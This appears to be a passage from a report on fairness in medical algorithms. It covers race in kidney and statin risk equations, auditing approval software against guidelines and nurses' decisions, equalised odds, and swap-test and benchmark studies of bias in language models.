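Experts should separate the question of whether race is a social construct from the question of whether medical equations should use it. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* supported removing race from kidney equations, arguing that race is a social and not a biological construct, that using it is medically unsound, and that it contributes to disparities. The first claim does not establish the second, because a social category can still predict a blood result when poverty, diet and medical care affect the body. The GUIDE panel also accepted that race is a social construct, yet it allowed race in some models. The disagreement is about how much accuracy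 is worth giving up to avoid classifying patients by race.

Separate votes on findings and values would make an expert panel's decision clearer. Suppose a panel agrees that adding race to a risk model would catch 20 more cancers per 10,000 patients and cause 300 more false alarms. A hospital that weighs missed cancers and false alarms differently could use the same estimate to reach its own decision. If the panel publishes only a recommendation, the hospital cannot tell whether it disagrees with the panel's findings or its values. Training in kidney disease gives a doctor authority on how creatinine behaves, but much less on how to allocate donor kidneys between people who have waited a long time and people who would benefit more.

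The separation can never be complete. Researchers make moral choices when they decide which outcomes to measure and how large an effect must be to matter. Even applying GUIDE's seemingly technical condition that race must have a "clinically meaningful" effect requires deciding how many patients a better prediction has to help. It is still better to state these choices openly, as the kidney task force tried to do, than to leave readers to find them.

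If part of the decision is moral, people who will live with the result have a strong claim to take part. The kidney task force made patients full members. GUIDE's organisers held two patient focus groups but presented the feedback to the experts at the last of their five meetings, when it was less likely to change the questions. Patients can also notice things that experts miss, as the objections to employment status show.

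A panel that includes patients may still not hear from those a rule disadvantages. On average, the British patients valued a favourable match at 4.2 years of waiting, but that figure barely reflects the views of minority patients. Non-white people made up only 7.7 percent of the patients who gave their ethnicity, compared with about 20 percent of kidney patients nationally. A panel should therefore report the views of affected groups separately and recruit enough people from each to make the figures reliable. It should also recruit outside the clinics, because some of the people a bad rule would harm most never reach a waiting list.

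## Can medical guidelines serve as the standard in a fairness evaluation?

An auditor can use a published medical guideline to determine who should get a treatment, then count how often the software departs from the guideline in each group. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at a clinic qualify for a heart scan. If the software recommends scans for 57 of the qualifying men and 38 of the qualifying women, and for nobody else, it misses 5 percent of the qualifying patients of each sex. The 19-point gap in scans then comes from the guideline. If the software recommended scans for only 28 of the qualifying women, it would miss 30 percent of them, and the auditor would have found a disparity.

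Using a medical guideline as the standard means testing for error-rate parity with the guideline's recommendations as the correct answers. Every flaw in the guideline, and every mistake people make when applying it to the test cases, therefore carries over into the evaluation.

### Anterior's test of its approval software

American insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Anterior sells software that helps with these checks. The software uses language models to read a patient's records, which can run to hundreds of pages, and applies the insurer's guideline for the requested treatment. It then recommends either approving the request or passing it to a person, but never refusing it.

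Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, three of the company's staff, compared the software's recommendations with the decisions of experienced nurses in 7,166 cases under 27 guidelines in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026). They rejected approval rates as a measure of fairness because medical need can differ between groups. They counted an error whenever the software and the nurse disagreed, which happened in 433 cases, or 6 percent. In 230 of these, the software approved a request that the nurse would have sent for further review, and in the other 203 it sent a request for further review that the nurse would have approved.

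They concluded that the software performed equally well for two groups only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in error rates lay within 5 percentage points of zero. This is a better standard than the absence of a statistically significant difference, which may only mean that the study was small.

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | Interval for the difference (points) | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
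|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 3,961 and 2,544 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | Almost 100% |
| Aged 22–50 and over 50 | 2,241 and 4,545 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | Almost 100% |
| Non-white and white | 164 and 757 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | 51% |
| Lower and higher income (judged by type of insurance) | 358 and 1,571 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | 88% |

Some guidelines are harder to apply than others, so a group that needs more of the harder ones could have more errors for that reason alone. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore used a regression to compare patients under the same guideline. The differences by sex, age and income stayed within the tolerance. For race, the intervals now extended beyond it, in one version from −4.7 to 5.5 points. Selvaraj and colleagues called this evidence inconclusive. The records stated a patient's race in only about 13 percent of cases.

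A tolerance of 5 points is generous when the average error rate is 6 percent. Given enough cases, software could pass with an error rate of 4 percent for men and 8 percent for women. The results for sex and age would hold even with a tolerance of 2 points, because both intervals lie within 2 points of zero. The result for income is less secure, because its interval includes a gap of nearly half the average error rate.

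A single error rate also combines mistakes that affect patients in opposite ways. Suppose the software wrongly approves 5 percent of one group's requests and needlessly delays 1 percent, and does the reverse for another group. Both groups have an error rate of 6 percent, but the errors mostly speed up approval for the first group and delay care for the second. Selvaraj and colleagues report the totals for each kind of mistake, but not by group.

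Adjusting by guideline can also hide a problem. If the software were bad at applying the guideline for sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people, Black patients would face more errors, but a comparison within each guideline would not show this difference. Anterior also published the unadjusted figures, so readers can at least check whether the adjustment changes the results.

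### Mistakes that the nurses share

The nurses worked from the same records and the same insurers' rules as the software. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups qualify for a treatment, but doctors write fuller notes about the first group. From those notes, the nurses recognise 95 qualifying patients in the first group and 80 in the second. Measured against the nurses' decisions, software that copied them perfectly would have an error rate of zero in both groups, even though five qualifying patients in the first group and 20 in the second would wait for further review. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may be biased. Checking for this would require comparing a sample of the nurses' decisions with the judgement of doctors who had examined the patients.

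An unfair guideline is harder to detect when it is the standard, because software that follows it perfectly will look perfectly fair. An auditor who used the old race-adjusted kidney equation as the standard would have approved software that kept a Black man off the transplant list while listing a white man of the same age with the same blood result. The same auditor would have penalised fairer software that ignored race and listed both men, because listing the Black man would have counted as an error.

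Less obvious assumptions can have the same effect. Danish doctors judge whether a fetus is growing normally from charts based on Scandinavian pregnancies. Chakradeo and colleagues warn that the charts may class healthy babies of Southeast Asian descent as too small, which leads to extra tests and worry for their parents. Software that followed the charts would reproduce these false alarms, and an evaluation that used the charts as its standard would not count them as errors.

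The rules in Anterior's study also came from insurers, who have a financial interest in them. The study of step therapy found that insurers' rules are often stricter than clinical guidelines. Selvaraj and colleagues are right that unequal approval rates don't prove bias, but publishing those rates beside the error rates would still be useful. If approval rates differed widely between groups but error rates were the same, an auditor would have reason to examine the insurer's rules.

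### Why treatment thresholds need accurate risks

Many guidelines recommend treatment for anyone whose risk is above a fixed level. Until 2026, the main American guideline on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, set this level at a 7.5 percent chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Researchers can follow patients and see who falls ill, so they do not need a nurse's opinion as a reference here.

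In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning behind a single threshold. They assume that a statin lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5 percent, and that its harms are the same for everyone. The benefit to a person is then 0.275 times that person's risk. Benefit and harm are equal at the threshold, so a threshold of 7.5 percent implies that treating 100 people does as much harm as about two heart attacks or strokes (0.275 × 7.5 = 2.1). Treatment is therefore worthwhile only for people above that risk, whatever their group.

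The rule works only if the estimated risks are accurate in each group, at least near the threshold. Suppose an equation understates one group's risk by a quarter. A member of that group with a true risk of 9 percent gets an estimate of 6.75 percent and no statin, although treating 100 such people would prevent between two and three heart attacks or strokes. The group's effective threshold is now a true risk of 10 percent. Checking average calibration across the whole group may not reveal this error, because an equation can be accurate for most patients and wrong near the threshold, as the race-adjusted kidney equation was.

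Some developers instead train models for error-rate parity, which computer scientists call equalised odds when it covers both misses and false alarms. In the next example, the software predicts everyone's risk exactly, and each group has 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 4% risk | 800 | 400 |
| People with a 12% risk | 200 | 600 |
| **Following the guideline** | | |
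| People treated | 200 at high risk | 600 at high risk |
| Share treated of those who would fall ill | 43% | 82% |
| Share treated of those who would stay well | 19% | 58% |
| **Equalised odds** | | |
| People treated | 200 at high risk, 228 at low risk | 434 at high risk |
| Share treated of those who would fall ill | 59% | 59% |
| Share treated of those who would stay well | 42% | 42% |

Under the guideline, every high-risk person gets statins and no low-risk person does, but the error rates differ widely between the groups because group B has more high-risk people. The least harmful way to equalise the rates is to give statins to about 228 people in group A who don't need them and withhold them from about 166 people in group B who do. The clinic would then treat 62 more people but prevent about 23 heart attacks and strokes instead of 26.

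Pfohl and colleagues observed a similar effect in models trained on American insurance records. Without any fairness penalty, a model's error rates followed the incidence of heart disease, and Black patients had the highest share of future cases flagged and the highest share of false alarms. The researchers then penalised differences in error rates increasingly heavily. A weak penalty did little harm and slightly improved calibration. A strong penalty made the error rates converge, but it also pushed the estimated risks towards the average, so they were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients. Net benefit, which weighs the good a treatment does against its harms, fell in every racial and ethnic group.

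Moving the thresholds to correct for the distorted risks recovered most of the lost benefit, but error rates then differed between groups again. With these corrections, none of the tested training methods did better for any group than an ordinary model trained on everyone. The ordinary model still overestimated risk somewhat, so leaving out fairness penalties doesn't guarantee accurate risk estimates.

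This is strong evidence against imposing equalised odds on decisions about statins, where prescribing them to one person doesn't leave fewer for others. It applies less well to kidneys, because a hospital with too few cannot treat everyone above the threshold at which treatment becomes worthwhile, and the shortage may harm some groups more than others. The argument also assumes that a given risk justifies the same treatment in every group. If side effects were more common in one group, the right threshold for that group would be higher.

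### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 the American heart associations replaced both the risk equations and the thresholds. The new equations, PREVENT, do not use race. According to *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, the new guideline recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment from a ten-year risk of 5 percent and calls it "reasonable" from 3 percent, after doctor and patient have discussed it. A statin is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 with a lower ten-year risk, if their thirty-year risk is at least 10 percent or their cholesterol is fairly high.

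Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, applied the old and new rules to a national health survey of 24,199 people. If only the firm recommendations count, about 3.0 million fewer adults take statins or should be offered them under the new rules. If the "reasonable" cases count too, the number rises by 20.8 million. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports another estimate of nearly 25 million more. The next table shows the percentage-point changes Diao and colleagues found in the share of each group taking or eligible for statins.

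| Group | Firm recommendations only | Including "reasonable" cases |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Black adults lose the most under the narrow reading and gain the least under the broad one. Diao and colleagues think the likely cause is the removal of race from the equations, since the old ones assigned Black patients a higher risk. They worry that the change could widen treatment gaps, because Black Americans die of heart disease at higher rates and already receive fewer of the statins that guidelines recommend.

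Whether the change harms Black patients depends on which equation predicts their risk more accurately. In a comparison of 298,276 patients, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* found that the old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while the PREVENT equations were close to accurate. If so, many of the Black adults who are no longer recommended a statin had little need for one. But *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* cites recent studies in which PREVENT underestimated risk in Black patients, poorer people and those with Medicaid or no insurance.

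The second paper suggests why results may differ between populations. PREVENT allows for the chance that a person dies of something else before having a heart attack, but it puts cancer, overdoses, suicide and injuries into one category. The paper predicts that PREVENT will underestimate heart risk where overdoses, suicides and injuries cause an unusually large share of deaths. Software that followed the new guideline perfectly could therefore still leave some groups undertreated, so a hospital should test the equations on its own patients.

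### When the software predicts the wrong thing

Accurate risk estimates don't help if they predict the wrong event. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the commercial tool that used healthcare costs to estimate need. Tools of this kind affected millions of people. Black patients had more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients with the same score, and removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

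This tool could easily have passed an audit against a written standard. Suppose a programme's rule is to enrol everyone whose care will cost more than $7,500 next year. Two patients have the same four chronic illnesses, but the white patient's care will cost $9,000 and the Black patient's will cost $6,000 because she has more trouble getting appointments. Software that enrols only the white patient follows the rule exactly.

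Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with direct evidence of illness. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer then confirmed it in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a new target that combined predicted costs with the number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. This reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 percent. Either figure suggests that most of the bias came from the choice of target, which a developer can change without waiting for equal access to care.

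This mistake is less likely with a clinical guideline than with a budget rule, because a guideline usually refers to illness. The statin guideline concerns heart attacks and strokes, which matter to patients in themselves. But an auditor still has to check whether the records understate illness in a group that sees doctors less often.

### Can a difference in accuracy be innocent?

An auditor may find that software is less accurate for one group although it follows the same guideline for everyone. Chakradeo and colleagues point out that such gaps can come from biology or from bias and may harm patients either way. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when groups differ in their health. More data would not remove the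 gap, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to judge.

Suppose the invented hospital uses software to read lung scans. In both districts, the software is right for 95 percent of patients with clear lungs and 75 percent of those with scarring. Scarring affects 20 percent of the Hillside patients and 60 percent of the Riverside patients, so the software's overall accuracy is 91 percent in Hillside and 83 percent in Riverside.

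Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to find out what explains such a gap:

T = accuracy in the group − accuracy among all patients, weighted to resemble the group.

For Riverside, the auditor gives patients with scars more weight until they make up 60 percent of the total. The weighted accuracy is 83 percent, the same as Riverside's, so T is zero and scarring explains the whole gap. Anterior's guideline-based adjustment serves a similar purpose.

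The right factor to control for depends on how the groups differ:

| Difference between the groups | What can explain unequal accuracy |
|---|---|
| They have different mixes of patients, but patients with the same features have the same risk | The patients' features |
| The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Who has the disease, if the software doesn't use group membership |
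| The disease causes different symptoms in each group | Neither alone, only the spread of risk scores from the best possible model for each group |

An auditor therefore needs medical knowledge to choose the comparison and interpret it. Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on American census data. People's recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in accuracy between racial groups when a model predicted whether they earned more than $50,000, but generally did not when it predicted whether they had public health insurance.

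The weighted comparison can fail to reveal a bad model. If the software reads scarred lungs poorly because its developers trained it on too few of them, T would still be zero. But if a better model could reach 90 percent on scarred lungs, Riverside patients would have a legitimate complaint that the comparison doesn't reflect. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also warn that neither the raw nor the weighted comparison is reliable when the data leave out certain patients, unless the auditor knows how those patients came to be left out.

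Explaining a gap does not necessarily justify it, since the city's neglect caused many of the scars. The 75 percent figure is probably more useful to the hospital than T, because it identifies the patients for whom the software needs to improve.

### Checking learned rules against medical research

Anterior's evaluation treated past human decisions as correct, but a 2026 study of donated kidneys used medical research to question such decisions. Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys that American teams recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted, partly because kidneys deteriorate while one hospital after another declines them. The organisations that place kidneys sometimes skip the official queue to save an organ, which is unfair to the patients at the front if the kidney would have been accepted anyway.

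In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated risking the loss of a kidney as twice as bad as skipping the queue unnecessarily, so the software suggests skipping the queue when the chance of early acceptance is below two-thirds. Two of the models produce readable rules, and a rule applies only if its 99 percent confidence interval lies entirely on one side of that threshold. These rules settled 93.5 percent of 21,574 test cases. The researchers would leave the rest to people, but used a more complex model in their place in the study.

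The rules describe what surgeons did in the past, which may no longer be good practice. The researchers therefore had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare 113 rules with 18 research papers and two official documents. It proposed keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. If doctors agreed with these proposals, the software could still handle about 87 percent of the kidneys that the rules had originally settled.

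One of the eight covers kidneys that score well on the donor index but come from donors who had very high creatinine and whose death was not recorded as due to lack of oxygen. Surgeons had often refused such kidneys, so the software had learned to send them outside the queue. The agent proposed keeping them in the queue, citing recent studies in which a sudden kidney injury in the donor did not necessarily shorten the life of the transplant.

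Those studies are about how well a kidney works after a transplant, while the model predicts whether anyone will accept it in time. If surgeons keep refusing these kidneys, returning them to the queue could waste more of them, however good they are. The reversal therefore makes sense only if surgeons also start accepting them more often.

The audit was exploratory. The agent chose the papers and devised the criteria for judging the rules, and no independent panel of doctors had validated its verdicts. The researchers had asked it to prioritize rules that rejected kidneys because of creatinine, so it is not surprising that six of the eight reversals concern those rules. The other two reversals concern rules about scarring in the kidney's filters. The studies behind these two covered only poor-quality kidneys, while the rules apply to better ones.

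These rules sort organs, not groups of patients, so the study does not test for discrimination. But choosing whether to keep, reverse or refer each rule would suit a fairness audit better than counting departures from past practice. An auditor could flag a rule that repeated an old race adjustment, even if every doctor had followed it. The approach would still lag behind the evidence, because a literature search could provide grounds to challenge the kidney multiplier only after someone had published research against it.

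### Vague rules, missing records and small groups

Guidelines often leave the decision open on purpose. For a patient with a ten-year risk of 4 percent, the statin guideline advises a discussion that considers family history and other factors. Two similar patients can properly reach different decisions, so there is no single correct decision to check the software against. If an auditor accepts either decision, the audit will find no errors in these cases. Excluding them would remove the decisions that depend most on discretion, where bias can most easily affect the outcome. It would be better to compare treatment rates in these cases among patients with similar risks and preferences, as conditional parity does.

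Guidelines can also conflict with one another or with their own earlier versions. When Diao and colleagues compared the old and new heart guidelines, about 22 percent of adults aged 40 to 75 without existing heart disease moved to a different risk category. During such a change, the same decision can be correct at one hospital and an error at another because they follow different versions. An auditor should choose the version before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with the other version to check whether the conclusion holds.

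Missing race records are a harder problem. Anterior identified patients' race only from clinical notes that stated it, and these patients may differ from the rest. The software disagreed with the nurses in about 7 percent of cases with a recorded race, compared with 6 percent overall. That difference may be due to chance, but nobody can tell from these data whether there is a racial gap in the other 87 percent of cases, where race wasn't recorded. Insurers could ask patients for their race directly and withhold it from the software.

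Even complete records may contain too few people from a small group. At an error rate of about 6 percent, an auditor would need roughly 2,200 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Anterior had only 164 non-white patients. Auditors often merge groups to get larger numbers, as Anterior did with all non-white patients, but this can hide the differences they are looking for. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* measured the calibration of the new heart equations with a ratio for which 1 is perfect. The ratio was 1.18 for Asian patients overall, but ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asian patients to 1.39 for Korean patients. Several insurers or hospitals could pool their cases to study such groups separately if they recorded ethnicity in the same way.

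## Can language models tell justified from unjustified differences?

A swap test gives a language model two versions of the same case that differ in the patient's stated group. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes. The test is easy to run because, unlike an audit against a guideline, it doesn't require a correct answer for every case.

A low flip rate is good only if the group should make no difference to the answer. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), which describes a benchmark that changes only a patient's pronouns, explicitly assumes that the model's reasoning should stay the same whether the patient is "he", "she" or "they". That is true of many medical cases but not all.

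In one case from Q-Pain, a 2021 collection of written cases for testing bias in pain treatment, a 62-year-old man is recovering from surgery to remove a brain tumour. He is ready to go home but still has significant pain at the wound, and the model has to decide whether to prescribe an opioid. If it prescribes one when the patient is white but not when he is Black, the difference is an error, because the wound is the same.

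Suppose a 60-year-old patient has a creatinine level of 3.0 milligrams per decilitre, and a doctor asks a model whether the patient's kidney function is low enough to join the American transplant waiting list. The 2021 equation estimates kidney function at about 23 for a man and 17 for a woman, and patients qualify at about 20 or below. A model that answers "not yet" for both would pass the swap test because its answer doesn't depend on the patient's sex, but the answer would be wrong for the woman, who would lose waiting time she was entitled to.

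Language models have made both kinds of mistake, repeating false claims about group differences and overlooking real ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, five times each. Every model repeated some debunked claims. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrongly said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

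### Tests that reward noticing a difference

Wang and colleagues sort fairness tests by what the right answer depends on. In a fact-based test, it depends on how the world is, such as which groups are overrepresented in a job. In a value-based test, it depends on what should happen, such as who should get a loan. In an association-based test, researchers examine what a model produces when nobody has specified whether it should reflect facts or values. For example, they may ask it to complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", then compare the occupations.

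They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring groups. More than half of the 37 were association-based. Only three made clear what the answer should reflect and also required the model to recognise a difference between groups.

Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, or 16,000 in total.

| Benchmark | Kind | What a typical question asks |
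|---|---|---|
| Religion | Fact | Which of two countries had a larger share of Christians |
| Occupation | Fact | Which group is overrepresented in a certain job |
| Law | Fact | Whether a synagogue may consider only members of one religion for a senior post |
| Asylum | Fact | Which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum because of persecution |
| Stereotypes | Value | Which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful |
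| Offensive phrases | Value | Which of two versions of a phrase is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Value | Whether a group should get extra help to enter an occupation |
| Cultural appropriation | Value | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party |

Every question offers two groups and a third option that treats them alike. The correct answer is one of the groups in half the questions and the third option in the other half. The letters in the next table stand for the number of times a model gives each answer.

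| | Picks group 1 | Picks group 2 | Treats them alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is correct | A | B | C |
| Equal treatment is correct | D | E | F |

The two scores are

difference awareness = A ÷ (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + D + E).

Difference awareness is the share of warranted differences that the model gets right. Contextual awareness falls when the model singles out groups where it shouldn't. Suppose a model correctly picks the group in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly picks a group in 300 of the second 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.60 (600 ÷ 1,000), and its contextual awareness is 0.67 (600 ÷ 900).

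Neither score means much alone. A model that singled out a group in every question, and chose the right group whenever a difference was warranted, would score 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 on the other score. A cautious model that found only 100 of the warranted differences and made 10 unwarranted distinctions would score 0.10 and 0.91. A model that always chose equal treatment would score zero for difference awareness, although it would pass any swap test.

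Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing would score about 0.33. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also had higher contextual awareness, but not higher difference awareness.

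The researchers then tested three of the larger models with four published prompts for reducing bias, one of which tells the model that it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic. The prompts almost always lowered difference awareness, most of all on the value-based benchmarks. The exception was asylum, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to choose one group than to deny asylum to both. The prompts also made some correct factual answers wrong. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

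A developer who trains a model to give stable answers should therefore check what else the training changes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this with 1,819 of these questions, scoring the 698 that require equal treatment separately from the 1,121 that require different treatment.

### Do models know more than their answers suggest?

In an October reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can often recognise relevant differences. In their view, models fall back on treating everyone alike because it is easier than spotting a difference and working out what follows from it in a single step.

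Their remedy has two steps. The model first receives short definitions of two principles from the philosopher John Rawls and picks the one that applies, either "liberty", which here means equal treatment, or "difference", which means that group membership matters. It then answers the original question. They tested this on the four value-based benchmarks with ten models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna. They left out the factual benchmarks because a wrong answer there may show only that the model lacks a fact.

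The two-stage method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The alternatives were asking directly, asking the model to reconsider, giving it only the definitions, and giving it worked examples from the same benchmark. The next table averages the scores over the ten models. Accuracy covers both kinds of question, so always choosing equal treatment would score 50 percent.

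| Benchmark | Difference awareness, direct | Difference awareness, two-stage | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Offensive phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

On the first two benchmarks, the models improved on both measures. On affirmative action, difference awareness rose by 28 points but accuracy did not rise, because the models also singled out groups more often when they should have treated them alike. GPT-5.6 Luna chose "difference" for 96.7 percent of these questions, although that answer was correct for only half of them. Its share of correct answers on the other half fell from about 44 to 14 percent.

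Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut has partly moved from the second stage to the first. In nine of the ten models, the labels were on average split more unevenly than 80 to 20. When the researchers supplied the correct label, average accuracy on affirmative action rose to 77 percent, so the models could often use a correct label they had failed to produce. On the stereotype and phrase benchmarks, even the wrong label made little difference to the answers, so the improvement there can hardly have come from the models working out which principle applied.

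They also searched seven of the open models for the neurons whose activity changed most when the label changed. Switching off the 100 neurons per layer most closely linked to "difference" lowered scores on questions that required a difference by 14 points. Switching off those linked to "liberty" lowered scores on the equal-treatment questions by 20 points, while switching off random neurons lowered scores by 0 to 2 points. Without a label, the "liberty" neurons were more active than the "difference" neurons in over 70 percent of the scenarios in six of the seven models.

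This suggests a tendency toward equal treatment. But the researchers found these neurons by changing one word in the prompt, so some of them may respond more to the word than to that principle. Overall, there is good evidence that prompts can make a model detect more differences, but much weaker evidence that models can already distinguish the differences that matter.

### Large swap studies in medicine

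Wang's benchmarks leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently, and most clinical studies use plain swap tests. The largest of these studies come from a team led by Mahmud Omar at Mount Sinai in New York. The hospital's announcement, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (Mount Sinai, 2025), describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each written in 32 versions that varied the patient's background. According to TechTarget, half the cases were real and half synthetic, and one of the 32 versions gave no background.

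Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models suggested CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

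The result for scans is the clearest sign of an unjust disparity, since a higher income does not make a scan more informative. Homelessness is harder to judge because a patient with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed that a patient with a home does not, so some of the extra urgency could be reasonable. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by telling the model to use only clinical severity and to ignore race, language, insurance and housing. If the answer still changes with one of these factors, the model has failed to follow the instruction, whether or not that factor should matter.

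In a second study, *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, each in 34 versions. Half of the cases involved cancer. Across 3.4 million responses, the models often recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even though they rated these patients as high-risk. The models also gave high risk scores to patients with low incomes or no job, but recommended fewer opioids for them.

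American doctors have tended to do the reverse and give Black patients less pain relief. The models might therefore be overcorrecting, or in some cases prescribing what doctors should have prescribed. A swap test cannot distinguish these possibilities because it has no correct dose to compare the prescriptions with. The inconsistency between risk scores and prescriptions is better evidence of a fault, since high risk scores went with more opioids for some groups and fewer for others.

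Smaller studies have not always found such gaps. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment regardless of race or sex. That study used 40 patient cases, so it could have missed a modest difference. It also tested different models.

Language models can also word their advice differently for different groups. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) had a small Llama model write 42,000 replies to medical questions from 84 kinds of patient, varying in age, sex and ethnicity. Replies to intersex patients had a reading level almost two school grades higher than replies to men and women. Indigenous patients also got harder text. But the replies were very hard to read for everyone, with an average level above grade 22, so the first priority should be to simplify the advice for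 all patients.

*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) tested whether models know when a patient's gender matters. It gave the models themselves a male, female or unspecified persona and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant or necessary to each case. Llama-3.1-8B called gender necessary in 15.4 percent of heart cases with a male persona and in none with a female persona. These percentages may represent only one or two cases. In one set of lung cases, the answers marked gender as necessary twice as often as relevant (44.4 and 22.2 percent), which is inconsistent because anything necessary must also be relevant. GPT-4.1 was more consistent across personas, but that doesn't show its answers were correct.

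### How many flips are noise?

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested six models on 150 American medical licensing questions in *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026). They put a short description such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question, using six combinations of race and sex, and compared each answer with the model's answer to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3 percent.

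The paper also gives a rate for each model, from 16.0 percent for MedGemma 27B to 59.3 percent for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36 percent, so they cannot measure the same thing as the overall figure. They may be the share of questions on which at least one description changed the answer.

Much of the change in answers may have nothing to do with bias. The software used age 45 whenever it failed to find the patient's age, and one case ended up describing a 45-year-old white male who "presents with" a 25-year-old woman taking an oral contraceptive. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the method a stress test. They did not check whether each new answer was better or worse than the old one. They also ran the medical models at a setting that adds randomness and did not report how often answers changed when the question stayed the same.

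That last figure can be large. In *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a model received each of 16 invented cases ten times, unchanged, and its action differed in 8.7 percent of pairs of runs. The figure was 2.2 percent for decisions about sending patients to intensive care and 17.9 percent for caution over controlled drugs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also show that the flip rate is a poor measure of bias even when an auditor knows the noise. Suppose a model recommends a treatment with probability p for one group and q for the other, and each run is independent. Then

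flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average rerun rate + (p − q)²,

where the rerun rate for a group is 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). If the model recommends an opioid to 30 percent of white patients and 20 percent of Black patients with the same condition, reruns alone would change 42 and 32 percent of answers, or 37 percent on average. Swapping race would change 38 percent. A serious disparity of 10 points has raised the flip rate by only one point. An auditor should therefore compare how often each group gets the treatment, and in which direction the answers move.

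Rerunning the same prompt doesn't capture every kind of instability, because a demographic swap also changes the text. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares gender swaps with harmless rewording on 919 medical exam cases and finds that the two changed answers at similar rates. In its repeat of the original Q-Pain experiment, four of the five statistically significant differences between groups had a counterpart when only the wording changed. A flip rate without a baseline is therefore weak evidence about fairness. The other studies still have value, because answers in the Mount Sinai research kept shifting in the same direction for the same groups, which noise alone should not cause.

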